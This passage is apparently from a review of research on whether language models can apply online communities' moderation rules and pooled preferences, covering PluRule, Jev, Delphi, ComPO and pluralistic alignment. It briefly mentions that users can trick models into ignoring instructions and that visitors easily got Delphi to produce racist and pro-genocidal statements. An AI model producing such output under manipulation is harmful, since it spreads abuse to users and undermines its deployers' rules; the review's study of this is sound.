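*Crossmod* (2019), by Chandrasekharan, Gandhi and colleagues, describes a tool of that name for Reddit moderators, which they designed after interviewing 11 moderators. The classifiers from the earlier study of 100 subreddits vote on each comment, so nearly all the votes come from classifiers for other communities. Four moderators reviewed comments from two subreddits with over ten million subscribers each. Crossmod's decisions matched theirs 86% of the time, and the moderators said they would have removed 95.3% of the comments it flagged.

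Yet 98.3% of those flagged comments were still online. Moderators act on few violations and may never have seen these comments. They may also judge a comment more strictly when asked about it alone than when working through a long queue. The four moderators still endorsed a standard built mostly from other communities' decisions. This is some of the best evidence that large subreddits share norms, but four people are too few to represent Reddit's moderators.

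Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2021) distinguished between the rules that a comment might break, which neither of the other projects did. Their paper, *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations*, introduced a dataset called NormVio. They searched for replies in which a moderator publicly cited a rule, and collected about 20,000 conversations that ended in a removed comment. For comparison, they added 32,000 conversations that moderators had left alone, taken from the same posts. They sorted the rules into broad types, such as incivility and spam, and trained a classifier for each type.

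In *Asking for It*, Samory, Pamfile and colleagues (2026) later retrained the NormVio classifiers on nearly the same data, giving them each comment and the name of its subreddit. They measured the results with macro F1, here the average of two F1 scores, one for comments that broke a given type of rule and one for all other comments. A program that never detects a violation scores a little under 0.5. The retrained classifiers scored from 0.66 for posting private information to 0.85 for incivility and harassment.

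One set of classifiers could therefore serve more than 2,000 subreddits fairly well, at least for broad types of rule. About half of the removals were for incivility, though, which weakens this result. The broad types also hide the differences that matter most here, because NormVio treats two subreddits' bans on "low-quality" comments as the same rule even if the subreddits mean different things by it. The dataset also leaves out every removal that a moderator did not publicly explain.

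### Giving a model the community's rules

A language model can read rules it has never seen before, so it does not need a fixed list of types. *Watch Your Language* (2023), an early test of this, gave each of 95 versions of a model the rules of one subreddit and asked whether it would remove a comment and which rule the comment broke. The correct answers came from removals that Chandrasekharan and colleagues had collected in 2016 and 2017, but the rules were those on Reddit's servers at the time of the test, so some of the models were probably applying newer rules to old comments.

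Kolla and colleagues ran a smaller test with GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (Chou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model correctly passed 92.3% of acceptable posts but caught only 43.1% of those that broke a rule. Kolla's team wrote 47 of the 144 rule-breaking posts and GPT-3.5 generated another 61, so most were artificial.

The largest test, *PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026), is more recent and uses only real comments. It contains 13,371 rule violations from 1,989 subreddits in nine languages, each paired with a comment from the same discussion that no moderator had acted on. A model receives one comment at a time, with the subreddit's description and full list of rules, and must choose the rule the comment breaks or answer "No rules broken". It may also receive the original post and the replies leading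 up to the comment.

Half of the comments are violations, so a program that always answered "No rules broken" would be right 50% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was right 57.6% of the time when given all the context, which Kachwala and colleagues describe as barely better than the trivial baseline.

That comparison understates how well GPT-5.2 did. The trivial program never finds a violation, but GPT-5.2 named the exact rule for 42.6% of the violating comments. Subreddits average about seven or eight rules, so random guessing would name the right one far less often. GPT-5.2 also cleared 72.7% of the compliant comments. Kachwala and colleagues report that every model scored lower when violations counted twice as much as compliant comments. GPT-5.2's score fell to 52.6%, but the trivial program's fell to 33.3%, so GPT-5.2's lead grew from about 8 points to 19.

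Still, GPT-5.2 would be a poor moderator. Suppose 50 of a forum's 1,000 daily comments break a rule. At these rates, GPT-5.2 would name the right rule for about 21 of them and wrongly flag about 260 of the other 950. The real number of false alarms would probably be lower, because PluRule takes its compliant comments from discussions where somebody had already broken a rule, and most forum discussions are calmer.

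Showing GPT-5.2 the surrounding discussion, the original post and any images raised its accuracy by less than 3 points, and more reasoning made no significant difference. Among the smaller Qwen models tested, the versions that reason before answering did worse than those that do not. These results suggest that the models needed information that was not in the rules or the conversation, or that some of the answers marked correct were wrong.

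### The "paid shills" rule

One example shows that a model can detect a problem but get the rule wrong. In December 2020, members of r/santamonica, a subreddit about the Californian city, discussed a lawsuit over the redevelopment of a hotel. One defended hotels as a source of customers and tax revenue. Another replied, "You must work for Dell", accused Dell of avoiding taxes on the hotel, and called him a crude name.

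The subreddit has a general rule about respecting other users and a rule against accusing people of being "paid shills" (people secretly paid to promote something) just because they disagree. The correct answer is the rule about shills, because the writer had no evidence that the other member worked for Dell. GPT-5.2 chose the rule about respect and gave the crude name as its reason.

The model's reason was wrong, since the name was aimed at Dell and the rule protects users of the subreddit. Its answer is easier to defend, because accusing another member of being paid by a developer is disrespectful, and a subreddit without a specific rule about shills might well treat it as incivility. PluRule gives this answer no credit, the same as it would give "No rules broken".

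A moderator explaining why a reply was removed has to cite the right rule. To avoid writing such a reply, a language model mainly has to identify it as unwelcome, which GPT-5.2 had done. PluRule's main score therefore understates how well a model could follow a community's norms in its own writing.

### Which rules were hard

GPT-5.2's accuracy varied considerably with the type of rule. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) lists how many pairs of comments PluRule's test set contains for each type. The rough 95% margins of error below are calculated from those counts.

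| Type of rule | GPT-5.2's accuracy | Pairs in the test set | Rough margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civility | 69% | 467 | ±3 points |
| Self-promotion | 63% | 385 | ±3 points |
| Hate speech | 53% | 72 | ±8 points |
| Evidence | 47% | 46 | ±10 points |
| Relevance | 44% | 33 | ±12 points |
| Low effort | 43% | 21 | ±15 points |

A score below 50% means that GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged compliant comments more often than it named the right rule for violating ones. The rules on evidence, relevance and low effort have so few pairs that the true accuracy for any of them could easily be above 50%. The evidence is a little stronger across all eleven types of rule on which GPT-5.2 scored below 50%, which have 554 pairs in total and an average score of about 44%. Picking out the lowest scores exaggerates the problem somewhat, but most of these rules do seem to be hard for the model.

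Kachwala and colleagues conclude that models can enforce universal norms but not local ones. Civility and self-promotion rules fit that conclusion, because they appear in the most subreddits and are among the rules that models apply best. There is little evidence beyond those two types, because the correlation between how widespread a type of rule is and how accurately models apply it was weak (0.11 to 0.40) and statistically significant for only one size of Qwen model.

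Written rules against hate speech are among the most widely shared norms, yet GPT-5.2 scored only 53% on them. It may have recognised that a comment was abusive but chosen a civility rule instead, as it did in the shills example. Moderators also disagree with each other about hate speech, which may be another reason for the low score.

### How reliable the answers are

PluRule's violations come from public replies in which moderators explained a rule. Kachwala and colleagues used a program to match about 9 million of these replies to the text of the subreddits' rules, and a language model to check the matches. Three of the researchers read 100 moderator replies and agreed with the program's choice of rule in 96 cases. This shows that the program usually identified the rule the moderator had cited, but not that the moderator was right or that another moderator would have cited the same rule.

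The "compliant" labels are less certain. They mean only that no moderator replied to the comment and that it had not been deleted, and moderators miss most violations. An oversight is less likely here because a moderator had been active elsewhere in the same discussion. But when several comments were equally suitable, the researchers chose the one with the lowest vote score, which may have favoured comments that members disliked.

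Rule-breaking comments wrongly labelled as compliant probably explain only a small part of GPT-5.2's false alarms. Park, Seering and Bernstein estimate that about 6% of the comments left up in 2016–17 broke a macro norm. If the same share of PluRule's compliant comments did so, and GPT-5.2 flagged all of them, they would account for about 6 percentage points of its 27% false-alarm rate. Violations of local rules could add more, but nobody has measured how many there are.

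The rule lists are also newer than the comments. Kachwala and colleagues downloaded the lists in November 2025, but the comments are from before March 2023, and some are much older. A violation's label is still fairly reliable, because the moderator's reply had to resemble a current rule closely. The other rules on the list may not have existed when the comment was written. If a subreddit banned political arguments in 2024, a model might apply the ban to a comment from 2020, and PluRule would count the answer as wrong even though the comment did break the rule as written.

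The selection also favours mild violations. The researchers needed the text of each comment and the discussion around it, so they left out anything that had been deleted or removed from the archive. Only 16,289 of about 672,000 moderators' replies that matched a rule produced a usable pair, mostly because of this exclusion. Moderators also tend to remove the worst comments without explanation. PluRule therefore contains many borderline cases and few of the threats and slurs on which communities agree most.

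### What past decisions add

Kim and colleagues found signs that a written rule may give a model little useful information. They asked ChatGPT which comments moderators had removed from 97 subreddits. With no information about the subreddit, it had an F1 of 0.56 and an AUROC of 0.59. Telling it the subreddit's name raised these to 0.70 and 0.72. Giving it the rules as well lowered them to 0.68 and 0.63.

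ChatGPT's training data presumably included information about many of these subreddits, which would explain why giving it a subreddit's name helped. It is less clear that the rules made the results worse, because the version with rules had ChatGPT judge whether the rules prohibited the comment instead of whether moderators would delete it. The rules may also have been years newer than the comments, as in PluRule. None of these F1 scores is much better than the 0.67 that comes from flagging every comment.

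Individual subreddits give clearer evidence. In r/fantasyfootball, where people discuss imaginary teams of real players, ChatGPT scored 0.32 when given the subreddit's name and 0.48 when given the rules. A classifier trained on the subreddit's own removals scored 0.82. It had learned that moderators often removed comments with phrases such as "thinking about starting", which people use when asking about their own teams. The subreddit bans separate threads about a single member's team, but such a comment might be acceptable in a general advice thread, and Kim and colleagues could not tell which threads the comments came from.

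In r/Games, the classifier had learned that moderators often removed comments criticising games companies, apparently because they thought such comments added little to the discussion. The rules did not clearly state this, so a newcomer who had read only the rules would have trouble predicting it. However, the classifier may have picked up accidental patterns as well as norms, as it did with neutral mentions of moderators.

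Samory and colleagues tested more directly whether a program can learn from some communities and then apply the written rules of others. Their system, ModQ, takes a comment and all of a community's rules as input and picks the rule that best fits the comment. They trained one version on Reddit and another on Lemmy, a network of independently run servers similar to Reddit. Lemmy publishes its moderation records, so the researchers could recover each community's rules as they stood when a moderator removed a comment.

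The better version of ModQ had macro F1 scores from 0.76 for formatting rules to 0.97 for rules against posting private information on Lemmy communities in its training data. The researchers also tested it on all the comments from 20 communities, and separately on all those about 20 rules, after keeping these comments out of its training. ModQ's scores fell in both tests, but it still did better than earlier systems on most types of rule. Training on other communities therefore helps a program apply rules it has not seen.

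ModQ's seemingly much better scores are not comparable with GPT-5.2's on PluRule, because Samory and colleagues gave credit for the right type of rule, while PluRule requires the exact one. ModQ also had an easier distinction to learn, because its acceptable comments on Lemmy were a random sample from each community. An insult in a political argument is easier to tell from a remark about a new phone than from another angry comment in the same argument. Twenty communities are also a small sample, especially if some had copied their rules from communities used in training.

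In their October 2026 benchmark, Mazzoni and Failla used PluRule to test whether moderators' past decisions help models judge comments. They tested two "System One Models", Jev and the open-source Laya, which read text as a language model does but return a choice and a probability instead of a written answer. Each model judged the same comments twice, first with only the subreddit's rules and then also with the five most similar comments that the subreddit's moderators had already judged. The table shows Jev's results beside those of GPT-5.2.

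| System and information | Comments | Correct overall | Right rule for violations | Compliant comments cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "No rules broken" | Test set | 50.0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, rules and discussion | Test set | 57.6% | 42.6% | 72.7% |
| Jev, rules only | Test set | 48.4% | 35.3% | 61.4% |
| Jev, rules and past decisions | Test set | 53.6% | 43.9% | 63.2% |
| Jev, rules only | Six largest subreddits | 52.7% | 37.1% | 68.3% |
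| Jev, rules and past decisions | Six largest subreddits | 65.1% | 62.3% | 67.8% |

In the six subreddits with the most data, Jev identified the right rule for many more violations when it used past decisions, with almost no increase in false alarms. When Mazzoni and Failla limited the past decisions to PluRule's training data, a version of Jev given fuller text improved by a similar amount, from 56.1% to 67.5%.

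The smaller gain on the whole test set may be due more to the data than to Jev. The test set includes all 1,989 subreddits, but the training data, which supplied the past decisions, includes only 861. The other 1,128 subreddits had no past decisions to draw on, and they account for about 40% of the test set. If the whole 5-point gain came from the remaining 60%, the gain on that part was nearly 9 points.

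Laya hardly benefited from past decisions. Its score rose by little more than a point on the full test set and fell by about the same amount in the six large subreddits. Past decisions are therefore useful only to a model that can work out what they have in common with a new case. The study also does not show how well the strongest language models would do with past decisions. Its comparison with GPT-5.2 used scores that Kachwala and colleagues had published, and GPT-5.2 received no past decisions. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which might score higher even with rules alone.

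Training a model on local decisions can have a similar effect. Chou and colleagues describe an experiment in which Zhan and colleagues trained small language models on removed and kept comments from 15 subreddits. These models were right 72.5% to 77.9% of the time and beat much larger models without this training.

### One definition for a whole platform

Software does much better when it applies a few broad definitions to clear cases. Chou and colleagues tested seven language models on posts from Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter whose moderators publicly label posts. They gave each model Bluesky's one-sentence definition of "rude", "intolerant" or "threat" and asked whether a post fitted it. Depending on the model and the label, the answers matched Bluesky's decisions for 84% to 98% of posts.

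The models agreed with Bluesky's moderators about rudeness 84% to 91% of the time. Two of the researchers judged the same posts, and agreement among them and the moderators ranged from 83% to 92%, so the models matched the moderators about as often as other people did. Three of the models were small enough to run on a home computer with a good graphics card, so this kind of moderation doesn't require the most powerful systems.

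This is good evidence that a model can apply a single broad definition, but the posts were unusually easy to classify. The researchers left out replies, pictures, links and mentions of other users, so nobody needed to follow a conversation. The posts without a "rude" label were a random sample, and most random posts on a social network are clearly not rude. A program that labelled every post "not rude" would have been right about 60% of the time.

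Some of the correct answers came from a filter rather than from the models. Chou and colleagues used three of the models through a Microsoft service that blocks harmful text, and they counted each blocked post as a "yes". In the test on threats, the filter blocked 255 posts for GPT-5 and 324 for GPT-4o. The filter and the model together still form a working moderation system, but the scores do not measure how well the model alone applied the definition.

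### Whether a rule can settle its own application

Bluesky's definition of rudeness applies only to posts "without constructive purpose" and includes no guidance on recognising them. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that this problem will remain even as models become more accurate. Their short paper is theoretical and includes no experiment. They point out that a community's moderators not only apply written rules but also discuss difficult cases, hear appeals and change their understanding of a rule as the community changes.

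A model also receives instructions from the company that built it, and these take priority over a rule in a community's prompt. A subreddit might tell a model to allow crude joking insults, for example, and find that the model still treats them as abuse. Neumann and colleagues add that users can sometimes trick a model into ignoring its instructions. The wording of a prompt matters too. Alipour and colleagues tried eleven versions of a moderation prompt on six models and found that smaller models were more sensitive to the differences.

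They also worry that communities might begin to write rules to suit the software. If a model misapplies "be civil", a moderator could replace that rule with a list of banned phrases. The model would then make fewer mistakes, but the new rule might no longer express what members meant by civility. Moderators who stopped judging cases themselves would also gradually lose the experience they need to notice the change in meaning.

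A new human moderator who had only the r/Games rules would probably make many of ChatGPT's mistakes, and would learn by watching what colleagues removed. Jev's results suggest that some models can learn in a similar way. But past decisions can only show what a community used to think. If a subreddit decides to tolerate more swearing, a model that relies on the subreddit's past removals will keep enforcing the old norm until moderators have made enough new decisions to replace them. Neumann and colleagues conclude that models should assist moderators and leave the decisions to them.

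### Different norms, thin rules or bad labels

When a model fails to apply a community's rules, the community may have unusual norms, its written rules may leave out too much, or the answer the model is scored against may be wrong. Some failures must come from wrong answer keys, because it is uncertain whether the comments PluRule labels as compliant really are, and moderators within one community often reverse each other's decisions. Even a model that understood the norms perfectly would therefore not get a perfect score.

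Random errors can't explain why past decisions helped Jev so much, though, because earlier cases would not help a model predict them. A consistent habit could explain part of the gain in the six large subreddits. If a subreddit's moderators cite the same rule for nearly everything, five past decisions would reveal that habit without teaching the model what any rule means. But this probably doesn't explain all of the gain, because Jev also improved at the simpler task of deciding whether a comment broke any rule, with accuracy rising from 64.4% to 71.1%.

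Mazzoni and Failla found stronger evidence that the written rules leave out too much. They gave Jev past decisions without the full text of the rules, and limited its choices to the rules that appeared in those decisions. Jev was right 72.5% of the time in the six large subreddits. Adding the text of the rules while keeping the same choices lowered this slightly, to 71.1%, so the text added nothing useful to the past decisions.

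Past decisions helped even more in a test where local norms could not have been the cause. Mazzoni and Failla also tested Jev on sentences labelled under Facebook's 41 hate speech policies, which are the same for every community on the site. Jev chose the correct outcome for 29.4% of the sentences when given only the written policies, and for 51.6% when also given five similar examples. A model can therefore need examples simply because a written policy is vague or overlaps with others, so its failures without them do not prove that communities have different norms.

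The main evidence that norms differ comes from comparisons between local and pooled training. Kim and colleagues, for example, found that classifiers trained on a single subreddit did better than a pooled one. The rules about fantasy teams and the removals in r/Games suggest some of the differences. But subreddits also discuss different subjects, and a local classifier may do better partly because it has learned which words are unusual there.

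A better test would be to give a model one subreddit's past moderation decisions as examples when it judges comments in another. If the model applied r/Games' civility rule just as well with examples from r/history as with those from r/Games, the two communities would appear to share a norm that neither had fully written down. If only the local examples helped, the communities' norms would probably differ despite the similar wording of their rules. Mazzoni and Failla drew every example from the same subreddit as the comment, so their results cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

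## Models trained on the pooled preferences of many communities

Companies shape what a language model writes partly through preference training, in which people choose which of two answers they prefer. Pooling many communities' choices is the most direct way to build shared preferences into a model, but it can stop the model from giving answers that a large minority wanted.

### From many choices to one score

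In the usual method, a program called a reward model learns to give every answer a score. The gap between two scores predicts how many people prefer one answer to the other:

share who prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If 60 of 100 raters prefer a joking answer to a question and 40 prefer a serious one, the two answers' scores differ by about 0.41. That gap reflects the 60/40 split but contains no information about who the 40 were.

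The minority's answer disappears in the next stage, when further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A setting called β controls how firmly this training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. If the training works perfectly, the result is:

odds of the joking answer after training = odds before × (60 ÷ 40)^(1/β)

If the two answers were equally likely at first and β is 1, the model jokes 60% of the time. At β = 0.1, a common setting, the odds of a joke rise to 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58 to 1. The serious answer then appears less than 2% of the time, even though 40% of raters wanted it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, skips the separate reward model but is designed to reach the same result.

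Pooling can also favour an answer that few people like best. Suppose 40 raters prefer the joke, 40 prefer the serious answer, and 20 prefer a bland compromise that everyone else ranks second. The compromise beats each of the other answers by 60 votes to 40, so training favours it as strongly as it favoured the joke earlier.

If the 60 people who want jokes belong to one forum and the other 40 to another, a model that is told which forum it is writing for can satisfy everyone. This information doesn't help if both forums are split 60/40.

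### Delphi

Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021, was an early and much-criticised attempt to train a model on pooled moral judgements. It takes a short description of a situation and returns a verdict such as "it's rude". *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the paper that introduced it, describes a training set of 1.7 million judgements by crowd workers, all drawn from existing collections.

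These judgements were less varied than one might expect from their number. About 1.5 million came from a collection called Social Chemistry and another 144,000 from a second collection built on it, according to Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Word on Machine Ethics* that both collections relied heavily on "Am I the Asshole", a subreddit where people describe a quarrel and ask who was in the wrong. Reddit users supplied many of the situations, but the crowd workers who judged them were mostly white Americans.

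On situations it had not seen, Delphi matched these workers' labels 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4. Delphi had a large advantage because it had trained on the same collection, while GPT-4 had received no examples. Delphi's verdicts could also change with context. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong.

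According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors to Delphi's site soon found it easy to get racist, sexist and pro-genocidal statements from the model. It also approved of spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children. The site added a disclaimer within days and later required visitors to accept terms. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes Delphi's developers as saying that it struggled with possibly unlawful acts, such as running a red light when in a hurry.

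Almost none of the crowd workers can have approved of genocide, so the worst answers probably came from how Delphi handled unusual wording. A model can fail to apply a norm that nearly everyone in its training data shares.

Talat and colleagues made a more basic objection. Delphi's developers called it a descriptive model, one that recorded what people think, but answering a user's question with "it's wrong" amounts to telling the user what to do. A model that must return one verdict also has to suppress some of the conflicting judgements that would be useful in a survey. They also argued that an average of existing opinions cannot replace the debate through which people change their norms, and that nobody can hold a program responsible for its verdicts. Finally, they complained that the data mixed morality with other matters. For example, Delphi labelled drinking soy milk with a soy allergy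 "bad".

Four years later, Jiang and colleagues conceded part of this. They described Delphi as predicting the judgements of American participants, acknowledged its "pervasive biases", and said that publishing the judgements did not mean endorsing them. They defended including social conventions, citing psychologists who see no clear line between conventions and moral rules. They also maintained that researchers' own values have less influence when a model learns from many people's examples than when researchers write principles for it. But they no longer thought examples were enough, and recommended combining them with rules imposed from above to correct prejudices that the raters share.

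Delphi's developers therefore came to favour something close to a behaviour standard with fixed limits. The critics' objection to single verdicts is partly an objection to Delphi's format, since a model that can write several paragraphs can describe people's disagreement and the reasons for it.

### Telling the model which community it is writing for

Delphi pooled all its raters' judgements. In *ComPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) instead recorded which subreddit each preference came from. They collected questions from 187 subreddits in five subject areas and paired replies to the same question. They counted a reply as preferred if it was posted later than the other but had at least twice as many upvotes, which partly corrects for the advantage of posting early.

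They then trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, on these pairs. In the ComPO version, the subreddit's name came before each question. The ordinary version was trained the same way but without the names. GPT-4 then judged which of two new answers was more likely to get upvotes in the subreddit. The researchers also gave ComPO the name of a random subreddit from the same subject area, to test whether it needed the right one.

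| Subject | ComPO with the right name beats the ordinary version | ComPO with the right name beats ComPO with a random name |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 57% | 52% |
| Science | 56% | 56% |
| History | 62% | 56% |
| Politics | 60% | 59% |
| Gender and sexuality | 55% | 54% |

A score of 50% would mean no difference. The correct subreddit name helped in every subject, most consistently in politics, where subreddits on the same subject can hold opposite values. A random name did less harm than one might expect, perhaps because it was sometimes the name of a similar subreddit.

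The size of these gains is uncertain because GPT-4's choices are not fully consistent. GPT-4 also compared both versions with a third model, which was given the subreddit but had no preference training. In history, it preferred the ordinary version to this model 65.4% of the time and ComPO to this model 64.8% of the time. The results in the other subjects were also nearly equal. This suggests the two versions should be about evenly matched, yet when GPT-4 compared them directly in history, it preferred ComPO 62% of the time.

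The benefit appears smaller with real votes. Kumar and colleagues also trained reward models to predict which of two actual comments had more upvotes. Adding the subreddit's name raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points, from about 65%. This agrees with VASTU, in which the best classifier gained almost nothing from separate training for each community.

People also compared the two versions' answers for eight subreddits. They preferred ComPO's answer 46.5% of the time and the ordinary one 37.1%, and otherwise called it a tie. The gap was widest for r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%. A pooled model may suit conservatives badly if its usual tone is more liberal than theirs. However, most raters were not regular members of the subreddits they judged for. ComPO also produced less gibberish (14.2% of answers, compared with 18.8%), which could explain part of its lead.

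The subreddit's name was most useful when the question itself did not reveal where it came from. For example, a general question about immigration could come from r/askliberal or r/Conservative, whose members prefer different answers.

### Testing models on thousands of communities

ComPO's 187 subreddits are a small part of Reddit. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tested 17 existing models on 12,149 items from 6,919 communities, with posts from December 2020 to September 2025. Each item has a question, about four replies, and an estimate of how the community divided its upvotes among those replies. The models also received a profile that GPT-4o had written from the community's popular posts and discussions.

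| Task | What the model had to do | Lowest and highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Preference identification | Pick the reply the community liked best | 30% and 40% correct |
| Preference distribution | Predict how approval was divided among the replies | Rank correlations of 0.01 and 0.17 |
| Community identification | Work out which community produced a pattern of votes | 29% and 84% correct |
| Community-consistent generation | Write a reply that suits the community | Ratings of −509 and 812 |

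Even the best model, DeepSeek-V3, was only moderately better than chance (about 25%) at picking a community's favourite from four replies. The correlations for the second task were close to zero. Some of this failure probably comes from the voting data, since Lin and Wei had to estimate upvotes and downvotes from net scores.

GPT-4o identified the right community 84% of the time, but it kept 92% of that accuracy when the researchers hid the votes. It could apparently recognise most communities from their topics alone, so the high scores are not strong evidence that models know what each community likes.

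DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, had the best rating for writing replies and the worst score for identifying communities. Lin and Wei suggest that long reasoning suits open-ended writing better than strict classification. A simpler explanation is that R1 may often have run out of space before it gave an answer, because they limited every response to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). When R1 predicted how votes were divided, its top choice was right less than 10% of the time, far worse than guessing, which also suggests missing answers. Its writing rating is questionable for a different reason, which is that the judges were three other language models and not members of the communities.

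Models did better on popular subreddits than on small ones, and better with raw conversations from a community than with a summary of its values. Jev similarly learned more from past moderation decisions than from written rules. A small community that wanted a model to suit it would therefore most need examples, but would have few to provide. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may have improved.

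### Three kinds of pluralism

ComPO and CommunityBench both assume that a model should give each community the answer it prefers. This is one version of pluralistic alignment, which aims to build AI systems that serve people with different values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three versions. Suppose a user asks whether it is acceptable to joke about a dead politician, and 70% of some population would say yes.

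- An Overton pluralistic model sets out all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that a society considers acceptable at a given time.
- A steerably pluralistic model answers from whatever point of view it has been asked to take, such as that of a satire forum or a religious community.
- A distributionally pluralistic model varies its answers to match the population, so it says yes in about 70% of conversations and no in the rest.

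Steering comes closest to a conditional standard. Setting out several views works well for questions of opinion, but less well for a request to write the joke, which the model must either write or refuse. Matching a population is useful for simulating a survey but would make a strange content policy. A model that refused the same request three times in ten would seem arbitrary, even to the people whose disagreement it reproduced.

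All three versions also need limits set from outside. Somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable and which points of view a user may choose. A model that matches a population's opinions will repeat the harmful ones as often as people hold them, unless a further rule prevents it. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge these problems but do not try to settle whose values should set the limits.

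They also tested whether standard training narrows the variety of a model's answers. They gave multiple-choice survey questions to models before and after training, and measured the distance between each model's spread of answers and that of real people (0 means identical). For Llama 2 13B, the distance to Americans' answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53, and the distance to Japanese people's answers rose from 0.40 to 0.55. The Japanese and American answers were only 0.26 apart, so after training the model was about twice as far from either country as the two countries were from each other.

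Most of the other comparisons went the same way, and the trained models also concentrated their answers on fewer options. GPT-3 barely changed on the survey questions and moved closer to people on a personality test, though the researchers were unsure exactly how OpenAI had trained the versions they compared. These models are old, and preference training may not have caused the shift away from human opinion. Alpaca, one of the trained models, also shifted, though it had learned from example answers without any comparisons between them.

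Variety can also disappear before raters state a preference, if the answers they are offered are too similar. Zhang and colleagues (2025), who built a dataset called Community Alignment, compared 21 leading models with 15,000 people in five countries. According to Ali, Zhao and colleagues' summary in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, the models' answers showed much less variation in preferences than people did. A rater who has to choose between two answers that reflect the same values cannot express a different view. Zhang and colleagues therefore proposed ways to generate more varied answers for people to choose between.

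The views that remain may also be closer to some groups than to others. In *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) compared how 11 models and 100 people judged everyday rules of thumb, and found that the models agreed more closely with younger people and those with higher incomes. A hundred people is a small sample for comparing age and income groups.

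### What happens when raters disagree

Ali and colleagues trained models on different groups' ratings to measure how much the choice of raters matters. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to questions about gender, and many of the questions were written to provoke bad answers. The ratings covered toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. Given the statistical method, these percentages probably refer to odds.

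The researchers then trained seven small models on ratings from one group at a time. Models trained on women's ratings were about 3 percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by about 5 points. The choice of raters therefore had a modest effect. Raters within each group also disagreed (alphas for toxicity were between 0.33 and 0.44), so a model trained on women's ratings would still suit many women poorly. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models, so "emotional awareness" here means what GPT-4o-mini rated as emotionally aware.

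The way the researchers combined conflicting ratings made more difference. The table shows how far each method reduced toxicity compared with an untrained model.

| Ratings used in training | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | 0.242 |
| The average rating for each answer | 0.229 |
| The majority's rating | 0.158 |
| One rater chosen at random | 0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

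Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement between raters contains useful information and that majority voting throws it away. The quantity of data may explain some of the differences between the methods' results. Raters gave different scores to about 85% of the answers, so the last method had little data left to learn from. But quantity doesn't explain why averaging did much better than majority voting, since both produce one rating per answer. If two people call an answer harmless and a third calls it extremely toxic, majority voting discards the third rating, while averaging moves the result towards it.

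Averaging all the raters together reduced the models' toxicity almost as much as keeping their ratings separate. This favours pooling, as long as the pooled ratings still reflect how strongly people object. However, the researchers measured only overall toxicity. They did not check whether people in the minority were happier with the new answers, and someone who found the original answers harmless might have preferred them.

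### Small models for separate communities

A company may not want to retrain a large model whenever it discovers a group that the model serves badly. Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, left the large model unchanged and attached six small ones to it. They trained the small models on news and Reddit posts from the political left, centre and right. Each writes a comment on the user's question, and the large model uses the comments in one of three ways:

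- to set out a range of views, it summarises all the comments;
- to take a chosen point of view, it picks the comment that fits best and bases its answer on that;
- to match a population, it works out a separate answer from each comment, then combines the answers according to each group's share of the population.

With ChatGPT as the large model, the summaries covered 29.0% of the values that a reference collection listed as relevant to each situation, up from 19.3% for ChatGPT alone. ChatGPT correctly judged whether a value supported an action, opposed it, or could do either in 73.0% of cases with the comments and 60.0% without. Its answers to international survey questions also moved closer to those of people in the countries concerned.

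The researchers then added a seventh model trained on texts about Asian or African cultures. This reduced the distance from survey answers in the relevant countries by 5.2% for Asia and 6.7% for Africa, without worsening results for other countries. The improvements are small, but they show that a company could correct a gap without starting again.

When the large model combined the small models' comments, its final answer used material from only about half of them on average, and about a third of the answer's sentences drew on none of them. The large model selects what to include, so its own training can still filter out a community's view.

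### Opinions, style and forbidden content

These experiments give good reason to think that pooling can hide disagreement and that information about the community can recover some of it. They provide much less evidence about what a model should refuse to write. Kumar and colleagues removed adult content and already-deleted comments from their data, so ComPO learned which of two tolerated replies people preferred. CommunityBench also relies on votes, and Lin and Wei suggest adding moderation records. Most of the tests of pluralism use questions about politics, morality or personality. The toxicity ratings that Ali's team collected come closest to the subject of a content policy, but they do not show what each group would forbid.

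The effect of pooling on forbidden content should depend on how closely people agree. If 99 raters in 100 would rather the model refuse than write a threat, the earlier formula with β = 0.1 gives odds of about 10²⁰ to 1 in favour of refusing. Real training is never that reliable, but a rule against threats is meant to override the minority. If 60 in 100 want the model to refuse to write crude joking insults, the same training produces a refusal almost every time, even on a forum whose members enjoy them. Pooled training therefore tends towards the majority's policy, which works well for threats but badly for that forum.

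Training by community would serve that forum better, but it could also teach a model to satisfy communities that enjoy real abuse. Feng and colleagues warn that hateful groups might want small models of their own, and say that anyone who uses the system should exclude models built for malicious purposes. Preference data cannot show which groups to exclude, since the members of a hateful forum would presumably vote to include their own.

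## What AI companies' policies, public consultations and incidents show

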